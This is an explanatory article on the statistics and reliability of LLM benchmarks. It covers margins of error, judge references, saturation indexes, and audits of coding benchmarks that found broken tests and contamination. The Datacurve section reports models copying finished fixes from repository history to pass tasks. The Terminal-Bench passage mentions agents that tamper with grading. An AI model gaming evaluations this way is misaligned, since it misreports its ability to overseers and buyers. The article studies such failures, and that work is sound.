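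The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages follow when there are enough tasks, according to the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually makes the margins far too narrow below a few hundred. The failure is clearest with a perfect score. If a model passes all 66 tasks of a small benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true pass rate of 96% would do the same about one time in fifteen. Even with 50 disagreements, the bell curve is a little generous, and an exact coin-toss calculation raises the required split from 32–18 to 33–17.

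Once several models pass some of the tasks in a small, very hard benchmark, a two-task difference between them is as uncertain as on any other test. Some people defend such benchmarks because nobody can solve very hard tasks by guessing. Wang accepts this argument for extreme cases, such as a model solving an important open problem, where nobody complains about a sample of one.

Launch tables also contain many comparisons. If two equally good models took forty unrelated benchmarks, about two of the benchmarks would show a statistically significant difference at the 95% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered formulas to any number of models and applies them to six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Six models make fifteen pairs, so a simple correction divides the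 permitted 5% error rate by fifteen. This would raise the 2.8-point threshold from the earlier example to just over 4 points.

*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, describes its routines as decades old, but evaluators often don't use them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a 2.8-point threshold should be 5.5 points.

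### Why a fixed reference stops informing

Tasks such as writing an essay have no answer key. Evaluators often have a judge, usually another language model, compare the new model's answer to each prompt with the answer from a fixed reference model. The new model's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer.

The Bradley-Terry model turns win rates into a scale of ability. It gives each model a strength s and assumes that

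probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is a logistic curve. It is steepest where the two models are equal and each wins half the time. It flattens further out, because a model that already wins nearly every comparison has few left to gain. The table shows what happens when a second model is half a unit stronger than the first. The last column gives the number of comparisons with the reference that each model needs for 80% power if the two are tested on separate sets of prompts.

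| First model's lead over the reference | First model's win rate | Second model's win rate | Comparisons per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50.0% | 62.2% | 250 |
| 1 unit | 73.1% | 81.8% | 360 |
| 2 units | 88.1% | 92.4% | 730 |
| 3 units | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1,760 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the last row needs seven times as many comparisons as the first because the gap between the two win rates shrinks faster than the noise near the top of the scale. The noise shrinks because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a 50% win rate to 0.045 at 95.3%.

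A tester can avoid the problem by comparing the two new models directly. The stronger one should then win 62.2% of the time, regardless of how strong the old reference is, and about 130 comparisons are enough to detect that. Comparing each model with a reference three units below takes 1,760 comparisons per model, or 3,520 in all, because both models beat the reference almost every time. Using the same prompts for both models would help, but each would still need about 950 comparisons if their results against the reference differed on 4% of prompts.

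### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard changed their baselines

AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its reference. A leaderboard in the project's documentation, *AlpacaEval*, lists win rates of 95.3% for GPT-4, 88.4% for Claude and 86.1% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 was therefore almost exactly three units above the reference. A successor half a unit better would have scored about 97.1%, and the test's 805 prompts were fewer than half the number needed to detect the difference reliably with separate samples. Version 2.0 replaced the reference with a preview of GPT-4 Turbo and also changed the judge.

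Arena-Hard started with a stronger reference model. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 sent to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. A judge model compared each new answer twice with one from GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

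Li and colleagues counted two models as separated when the 95% confidence intervals of their scores didn't overlap. Among twenty leading models, the test separated 87.4% of pairs, while the older MT-Bench separated 22.6%.

Newer models soon pulled ahead of this reference too. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, which records the results of 72 models on the original test, OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest average, 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models in third to fifth place are within 0.002 of each other. Version 2.0 uses o3-mini as the reference for 500 hard technical prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative ones. Both references score 50.0 by definition, but in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), o3 already scores 86.8 on the hard prompts and 92.4 on creative writing. Each change of reference moves the leading models back to the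 steep part of the curve but makes the new scores incomparable with the old ones.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of reference matters. They had judges compare every pair of 22 models on Arena-Hard 2.0's 750 prompts, then checked how well each model would have served as the only reference. The strongest and weakest models made the worst references. When o3, the best of the 22, was the reference, about 500 of the 750 prompts were useless for ranking the other models because o3 beat all of them on those prompts.

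A prompt is informative for two models if their results against the reference differ. A paired comparison depends on the same kind of disagreement. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share. To detect a slight advantage, where the better model wins 55% of the informative prompts, a tester would need about 1,010 prompts with o3-mini or 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

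Arena-Hard's choice of o3-mini therefore suited those 22 models. It may not suit the much stronger models of late 2026, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that the reference has to get stronger as the models under comparison do. For two or three models, they recommend dropping the outside reference and comparing every pair. Three models make three pairs, so this takes no more judgements than comparing each with a fourth model.

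### When preferences don't line up

Ranking models through a reference also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the reference and the reference beats B, then A should beat B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it failed on between 4% and 8.5% of prompts, depending on which three models were compared, and the rate was highest when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was above 20%.

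Most of these contradictions cancelled out over the whole test. Xu and colleagues found no three models where the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first overall, but the win rates weren't always consistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%.

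When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of that movement is probably noise among models of similar strength. A round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other, agreed somewhat better with human votes, raising the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. To save money, a tester can match each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength, as Swiss-style chess tournaments do. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) suggests that varied opponents may partly explain Chatbot Arena's narrow margins of error, though the site also collects far more votes than an automatic test.

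The judge also adds noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times, with identical instructions and the temperature at zero. The overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another. These changes mostly cancelled out in the total, but GPT-4.1 mini still ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs, because several neighbours were within about two points.

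### Which tasks carry information

A benchmark task is a bit like an opponent with a fixed strength. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, replaces the second model in the logistic formula with the difficulty of a task:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

One task gives p(1 − p) units of information about a model's ability, where p is the model's chance of passing. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that this information is highest when the model has an even chance and approaches zero when the model is almost sure to pass or fail. A hundred tasks that the model has a 50% chance of passing measure its ability as precisely as about 530 tasks that it has a 95% chance of passing.

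Tasks that every model passes, or that every model fails, don't affect the ranking. Suppose the leading models all pass the same 350 of 500 tasks and all fail another 75. Their order then depends entirely on the remaining 75. Reporting results only for those 75 would make the gaps look larger, turning a 14-task lead from 2.8 percentage points into almost 19. Removing the other tasks would save money but wouldn't strengthen the evidence, because the lead would still be 14 tasks and the models would still disagree on the same number of tasks.

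Adaptive testing is meant to get more information for that money. The tester starts with a rough estimate of a model's ability, gives it the task that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats until the margin of error is small enough. The most informative tasks change as models improve. In a simulation with questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that the best questions for measuring a weak model are very different from those for a strong one.

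The method relies on estimates of each task's difficulty, which come from earlier models' results. This is a problem for a new frontier model, because if no earlier model has passed a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Choosing tasks cleverly also can't help much when the collection has no difficult tasks left.

Adaptive scores are also harder to interpret. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an AI agent in commercial use, warns that the pass rate on the selected questions may not resemble the pass rate on the full benchmark. If the selection works perfectly, weak and strong models will both pass about half of their tasks, and only their estimated abilities will differ. They will also have attempted different tasks, so a tester can't pair all their results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the alternative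 of giving every model the same informative subset of tasks, which may measure some models less accurately.

Wang is more sceptical of item response theory and cites two earlier analyses in which it worked poorly for language models. When a model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next, a few questions can't give a reliable result, even if they are carefully chosen.

A single ability scale can also hide differences between skills. On such a scale, the stronger model has the better chance on every task, but Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Fable 5.1 by about six points on DeepSWE and loses to it by almost 37 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Unless the DeepSWE gap is noise, one number per model can't reproduce both results. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) estimates several abilities at once and picks the tasks that most reduce the combined uncertainty.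 This describes each model more fully, but if each leads on a different ability, a buyer still has to decide which ability matters more for their work.

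## A study of sixty benchmarks

Theory shows that small tests can't separate models of similar strength, but not how many of the tests in use have this problem. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar and colleagues presented a study of sixty well-known benchmarks in which they tried to count the ones that do and find out which kinds last longest. They found that nearly half are saturated, though that figure depends heavily on a few choices in the calculation.

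### Choosing and describing the benchmarks

The team started with 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents mention 190 benchmarks. To stay in the study, a benchmark from this group had to appear in at least five of the documents, be text-only, and have public documentation, clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. A search of 186 highly cited papers added only two more. The team then looked for benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests and tests with open-ended answers.

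The final sixty include old language tests such as GLUE, from 2018, as well as MMLU, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They aren't a random sample, because the five-report rule favours popular tests and the leaderboard rule excludes tests that everyone has abandoned, some probably because they were saturated.

Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, languages, answer format, authorship and known defects. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team then checked for consistency across all sixty. They missed at least one mistake, in an example table that lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions instead of 198.

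### The saturation index, step by step

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected in that gap. On a 500-task test where the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth-best 79.6%, for example, the gap is 1.3 percentage points.

1. The spread of the top five is 80.9 − 79.6 = 1.3 percentage points.
2. The effective test size is the square root of the real one, n^0.5, so 500 tasks count as about 22.4.
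3. The standard error of the gap is √((0.809 × 0.191 + 0.796 × 0.204) / 22.4), or 11.9 points.
4. The normalised range R is the spread divided by this standard error: 1.3 / 11.9 = 0.11.
5. The saturation index is e^(−R²), which comes to 0.99.

The index is near 1 when the top scores are very close together compared with the noise, and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "low" from 0.01, "moderate" from 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

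The second step, taking the square root of the number of tasks, is unusual. The sixty benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the team wanted to keep the largest from dominating the results. Counting all 500 tasks in the example would lower the standard error to 2.5 points, raise R to 0.52 and reduce the index to 0.77.

### Why the count is fragile

With the default setting, 29 of the sixty benchmarks have an index of 0.7 or above, and 14 of those reach 0.9. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size instead, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the sixty (18.3%) stayed in the same band. The table below shows the effect in five cases from the paper. Its last column gives the result with every task counted.

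| Benchmark | Tasks | Top-five spread | Index, default | Index, full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, moves from "very high" to "low", although its best and fifth-best models are only five problems apart. The paper describes most band changes as moves to a neighbouring band, but MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each move three bands.

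Neither setting works well for every test. Suppose five equally good models take the same 500 tasks and score around 80%. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 3 points by chance, and would exceed 5 points only one time in twenty. The default setting rates any gap up to about 7 points as high saturation, and even a ten-point gap gets an index near 0.5. It therefore rates some tests as highly saturated even though they can distinguish the best model from the fifth. The problem is worse on larger tests. With 10,000 tasks, the gap would rarely exceed about 1 point by chance, but the default still rates gaps of up to 3.4 points as high saturation.

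Counting every task causes the opposite error. The limit for high saturation on 500 tasks then falls to 1.5 points, and the scores of five equally good models would usually spread further than that by chance. The index would therefore not class the benchmark as highly saturated, even though it could not rank those models.

The bands also conflict with the paper's own significance test, which treats the top models as alike when R is 1.96 or less, a limit that corresponds to an index of only 0.02. By this rule, Humanity's Last Exam can't separate its best model from its fifth, despite a gap of 11.4 points, yet the paper describes it as strongly discriminative. That description is reasonable. The rule gives a different result because the calculation uses a reduced test size, and with all 2,500 questions the gap is almost nine standard errors.

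The result also depends on the fifth-best model. On FrontierCode 1.1, the top three models nearly tie and the fifth is well behind. An index based on five models would therefore show a much wider spread than one based on three, but the benchmark would still not help a buyer choose among the top three. When Akhtar and colleagues used three models instead of five, about half of the sixty benchmarks changed band.

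### Clusters far below the ceiling

The paper's definition of saturation requires top scores to be both similar and close to the benchmark's practical ceiling, but the index measures only whether they are similar. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 30%.

LiveBench has one of the highest indexes in the study, but its top models score only around 79%, which the paper suggests is stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include both nearly solved tests and tests on which current models happen to score about the same. The paper's conference slides use the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that can end after a breakthrough in how models work. Anyone who had retired such a test when scores first converged would have missed the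 later progress.

The index also depends on when the scores were collected. GPQA Diamond has an index of 0.88 with the correct 198 questions and the 2025 scores in the paper. (The mistaken figure of 564 questions gives 0.80, which is in the same band.) The index rises to 0.93 with the five best scores in OpenAI's September 2026 table.

### Which benchmarks last

The team tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark last.

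| Expected to resist saturation | Result |
|---|---|
| Private test sets, compared with public ones | No reliable difference |
| Multilingual tests, compared with English-only ones | Less saturated, but also much younger (33 months on average, against 49) |
| Human-written tests, compared with wholly or partly synthetic ones | Unclear; the synthetic tests are recent and show little saturation so far |
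| Open-ended answers, compared with multiple choice and similar formats | No meaningful difference |
| Newer and less popular tests, compared with older and more popular ones | Small, uncertain effect of age; none shown for popularity |
| Varied questions, compared with questions built from a template | No significant difference |

The effect of age is weaker than the abstract implies. Of the benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this trend isn't statistically significant. Each group contains only twenty-odd benchmarks, so the difference of about 12 points is smaller than its standard error. The figures also compare different benchmarks at one moment rather than following the same ones as they age. For someone reading a launch table, the 42.9% is more useful than the trend,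 because it means they can't assume that a recent benchmark separates the leading models.

Benchmarks with more citations had higher indexes in the raw data, but the relationship was no longer significant once the team accounted for the benchmarks' age. The number of developer reports that used a benchmark also had almost no relationship with its index. The paper's explanation is that companies keep optimising their models for the same fixed tests, which gradually brings the models' scores together. This is plausible, but models also improve for other reasons, and a fixed test gets easier for all of them. The conference version of the paper acknowledges that the analysis doesn't identify the cause.

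Larger tests had lower indexes, even after a regression controlled for the other properties. Some of this is built into the formula. If the top five models are spread over 5 points around 80%, the index is 0.93 for a 100-task test and 0.46 for a 10,000-task test, because the larger test has a smaller standard error. Using larger tests is still good advice, but the result would hold even if a test's size had no effect on how companies train their models.

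The abstract gives more weight to authorship. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard remained unsaturated after years of use. The study included 24 expert-written benchmarks and 18 crowdsourced ones, and the crowdsourced ones were older on average. Experts may also write harder questions. If that explains the difference, a crowdsourced test of equal difficulty would last as long.

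Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing tests regularly and adding questions written so that current models fail them. Their main examples of durable designs are Dynabench, the full BIG-Bench collection and broad evaluation frameworks that measure several kinds of behaviour. Neither Dynabench nor the full BIG-Bench is among the sixty benchmarks, so the study's data can't show that they resist saturation. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are in the data and do get new questions, yet their saturation indexes are 0.99 and 0.77. New questions help protect a test against leaks, but they give models more room to improve only if they are also harder.

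### Do private test sets help?

Testers often keep questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite two analyses that support this concern. In one, Balloccu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had received about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In the other, researchers hid parts of real test questions, and GPT-4 and Claude were suspiciously good at restoring them.

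The paper's slides put private test sets under the heading "Myth Busting", which is too strong for the evidence. The latest version of the paper counts only four private benchmarks among the sixty. (The conference copy counts eight, and both versions report no meaningful difference between private and public benchmarks.) Twenty-nine of the sixty benchmarks are saturated, so four chosen at random would include no saturated ones about 6% of the time. Even if secrecy had worked perfectly and none of the four private benchmarks was saturated, that result could plausibly be luck.

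Eight private benchmarks would help only a little. If only two of them were saturated, their rate would be about half the overall rate, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The team compared the index values themselves, which contain more detail than a yes-or-no count, but a comparison with four or eight private benchmarks could still easily miss a moderate benefit.

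A better argument against relying on secrecy doesn't depend on the study's data. Hiding the questions can stop a company from training on them, but it can't stop models from getting better at the subject. If two models honestly score 97% and 98% on a secret 200-question test, nobody can rank them any more confidently than if the test were public. Companies can also train on similar questions once they know the general style of a test. This is the paper's explanation for its result, although the study didn't measure how much of this happens.

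Secret questions still help show whether a model's score is inflated. According to the data company AfterQuery, Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set of questions alongside the public ones. If the public questions leak into a model's training data, the model should do much better on them than on the private set. A secret test may therefore deserve more trust as a measure of what a model can do, even when it is no better at ranking the leading models.

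### Later versions and other evidence

The first abstract, from February 2026, said that hiding test data "shows no protective effect" and that expert-written benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. The latest abstract says much the same, attributing resilience to expert curation rather than to "public test data". It still says that saturation increases with age, without mentioning that the trend isn't significant. It no longer says that all sixty benchmarks came from developers' technical reports, which fits the paper's account of adding some from elsewhere.

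A different definition of saturation can give a very different count. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) began with 56 benchmarks and excluded those on which the best model was barely ahead of the median model, with a normalised gap below 0.05. This removed four benchmarks, about 7%, whereas 48% were saturated in the study of sixty. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different benchmarks and models and measured different things. A test that easily distinguishes a leading model from an average one may still be useless for choosing among the top five.

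The same applies to developers whose models are behind the frontier. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the two tests on which Indian models have their strongest results. The Indian models' scores may still show real progress, but the missing frontier scores make a direct comparison harder. They also leave any index based on public leaderboards with old data. The five MATH-500 scores in the study all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Companies may drop a test because of cost or marketing as well as saturation.

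In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that the count of 29 weakens the case for treating small score differences as meaningful but doesn't prove that the benchmarks are invalid. This seems right, and it holds even if the true count is well above or below 29. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, readers have to work out for themselves whether a gap is larger than the noise.

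### When saturation is good news

Saturation is good news when the test is valid and the leading models have mastered the skill it measures. Akhtar and colleagues see a problem when scores bunch together because the test is too small or too coarse to distinguish the models, which may still differ in ways that matter to users.

The index can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to look at the test itself. The best model in the study misses only four of the 500 problems in MATH-500, which suggests the test is the good kind. But the annotators marked it as contaminated, meaning that some of its problems or solutions may have been in the models' training data. A user could learn more by giving the same models new problems of similar difficulty. If they still solve nearly all of them, the skill is real and the test has served its purpose.

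Many benchmarks besides MATH-500 have known defects. The annotators found documented problems in 40 of the sixty benchmarks, including leaked questions, wrong answers and ambiguous wording. These 40 were more often saturated than the other twenty, but they were also about 21 months older on average. Defects may push scores together, or researchers may have had more time to find defects in older tests.

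## What audits of test items found

Someone has to check a benchmark's tasks one by one to find out how many are wrong and how much the errors change its scores. A list of known defects, like the one Akhtar and colleagues' annotators compiled, doesn't show either. In 2026, OpenAI and the startup Datacurve checked the tasks in the two best-known coding benchmarks, and OpenAI stopped recommending both.

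*Agentic Benchmarks*, from the Kang Lab at UIUC, sets two conditions for a good task. A model should be able to solve it only if it has the intended skill, and the grader should pass only correct work. The coding benchmarks often failed both conditions.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bug reports and feature requests that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the written request and the code as it stood before the change. Its solution must pass hidden tests, which check that the new behaviour works and that nothing else has broken. The developers wrote these tests for their own solution, so the tests sometimes depend on details missing from the request. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

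By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required one particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the request didn't describe. Another 5.1% had other problems.

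One of the narrow tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user asked for the diagrams to include the data types that programmers write into their code. The developer who added this put part of the work into a new function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name. A model given only the request would use the same name only by chance. Its code can produce the diagrams the user wanted and still fail, because the tests crash when they can't find get_annotation.

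The tests for one task from the mathematics library sympy are too broad. The original developer fixed three bugs in one update. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fix the bug they were told about and still fail.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them, and broken tasks are common among such tasks. A "hard" version of a benchmark, built by keeping the tasks that models fail, will have the same problem. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, still well above Epoch AI's previous estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI's engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks. Any test that accepts wrong solutions would probably be among those, because models would usually pass it.

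### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the request didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have introduced this setting in version 4.1 or 4.2, and then added it. Knowing about Django's releases meant that the model could pass without working out the solution from the request and the code. A human programmer who had read the release notes could have done the same, and that knowledge would be welcome in ordinary work.

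To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of it. In the most serious cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models had seen at least some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recited details of the bug report and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment beside the changed lines. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short piece of the task description.

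OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. The audit doesn't fully support this, because OpenAI didn't measure how much of the recent progress came from memorisation or publish how many tasks each model recognised. Without those numbers, nobody can correct the scores. But the 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 points, and LLM Stats puts Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.2, so a small difference in the two companies' training data could easily determine which model ranks first.

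OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other companies to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being and promised more privately written tests, like those in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work.

### Datacurve's check of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to this benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. But Scale AI took these tasks from the history of existing projects too, so they could have the same weaknesses.

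In late May 2026, Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's grading. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. The benchmark's own tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. In one case, a model solved the task but failed because the tests tried to load a function that existed only in the original developer's version.

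A random sample can reveal both lenient and strict tests, while OpenAI's selection of hard tasks could reveal mostly strict ones. The sample was small despite its roughly 900 attempts, because a test that is too strict will probably reject correct work from several models. If each test misjudged either all attempts at its task or none, the 24% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. It is also unclear what the rates are percentages of. VentureBeat adds them up to report wrong verdicts on about a third of attempts, which makes sense only if both are percentages of all attempts. In that case, the tests rejected more than 24% of the correct solutions.

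Datacurve also found that, as on SWE-bench, the models worked on a computer that held the project's full history, including the finished fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Copied fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The Gemini models copied the fix about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. If a model scores 60% and 18% of its passes are copied, its score without them is 49%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

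Datacurve had a commercial interest in these findings because it was launching a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. The same language model found far fewer grading errors in DeepSWE, where the tests rejected correct work 1.1% of the time and accepted wrong work 0.3% of the time. Datacurve published the tasks, the models' attempts and the testing software, so others can check its work.

### DeepSWE

DeepSWE has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI says that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so they shouldn't be in existing training data. The tests check what the finished program does rather than how the model wrote it. The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Pro, as Datacurve's solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120.

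At launch, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a gap between two models scoring near 60% on 113 tasks must be about 9 points to be convincing, or somewhat less if each model is run several times. GPT-5.5's 16-point lead over Opus is therefore convincing, but GPT-5.4's 2-point lead over Opus is not.

Scores across all the models Datacurve tested spanned 70 points on DeepSWE but only 30 on SWE-bench Pro. This suggests that some of the near-ties on SWE-bench Pro, the older test, came from the test itself. But a wide range doesn't prove that a test is accurate, and part of the difference in range comes from weaker models rather than the leaders. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

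In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) checked whether the benchmark's official solutions pass their own tests. At first all 113 failed because Kim's computer lacked software that the tests needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, possibly because of broken tasks, unreliable tests or changes in other software since Datacurve built the benchmark. This check can't detect tests that reject other correct solutions, but it took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so benchmark makers have little reason to skip it.

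### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

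- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI put the total at about 30%. It may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

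The broken tasks had four main kinds of problem. Some tests were too strict about details, and some instructions left out things that the tests required. Other instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Some tests also covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

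If every broken task had rejected correct work, an honest model could have scored at most about 73%, even using the agents' lower count of broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the expected details, or remembered or looked up the original solution. The audit doesn't show how much each contributed, so the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% may overstate how much the models improved.

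OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and didn't name a replacement. It stood to gain from this because GPT-5.5 had done badly on a hard version of SWE-bench Pro. But Datacurve had reported similar faults two months earlier. Readers also don't have to trust either company to see that a test expecting two spaces contradicts instructions asking for one.

### A new test and a new ranking

Artificial Analysis had already replaced its hard version of SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June 2026 in its Coding Agent Index, a combined score for coding models and the programs that run them. According to The Decoder, it made the change because some models had copied solutions from the histories of the software projects used in the benchmark.

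OpenAI's Codex program with GPT-5.5 immediately rose from 65 points to 76, although the model had not changed. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and one point behind Claude Code with Fable 5, at 77. The index averages three benchmarks, so a rise of 11 points means GPT-5.5 scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than the 31 it had scored on the hard version of SWE-bench Pro.

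It isn't clear how much of this rise came from better grading, because DeepSWE also has longer tasks from different projects, and GPT-5.5 may be better at those. Either way, a buyer who ruled out GPT-5.5 in May because of this index might have shortlisted it in June.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. FrontierCode 1.1 replaced DeepSWE in October, and FrontierCode 2.0 replaced version 1.1 in November. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same tasks as version 4.0, but its makers corrected graders that had rejected valid solutions. A language model now reads every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench, and an attempt scores zero if the agent copied a published solution or tampered with the grading. These changes are sensible, but because of them a reader can't compare one model's index score from May with another's from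 November.

### How grading errors change a gap

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and 20 of them have tests that reject correct work. Model A can solve 95% of the tasks in both this group and the other 80, and model B can solve 85% in both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can really solve | 95 | 85 |
| Score if both models fail all 20 broken tasks | 76 | 68 |
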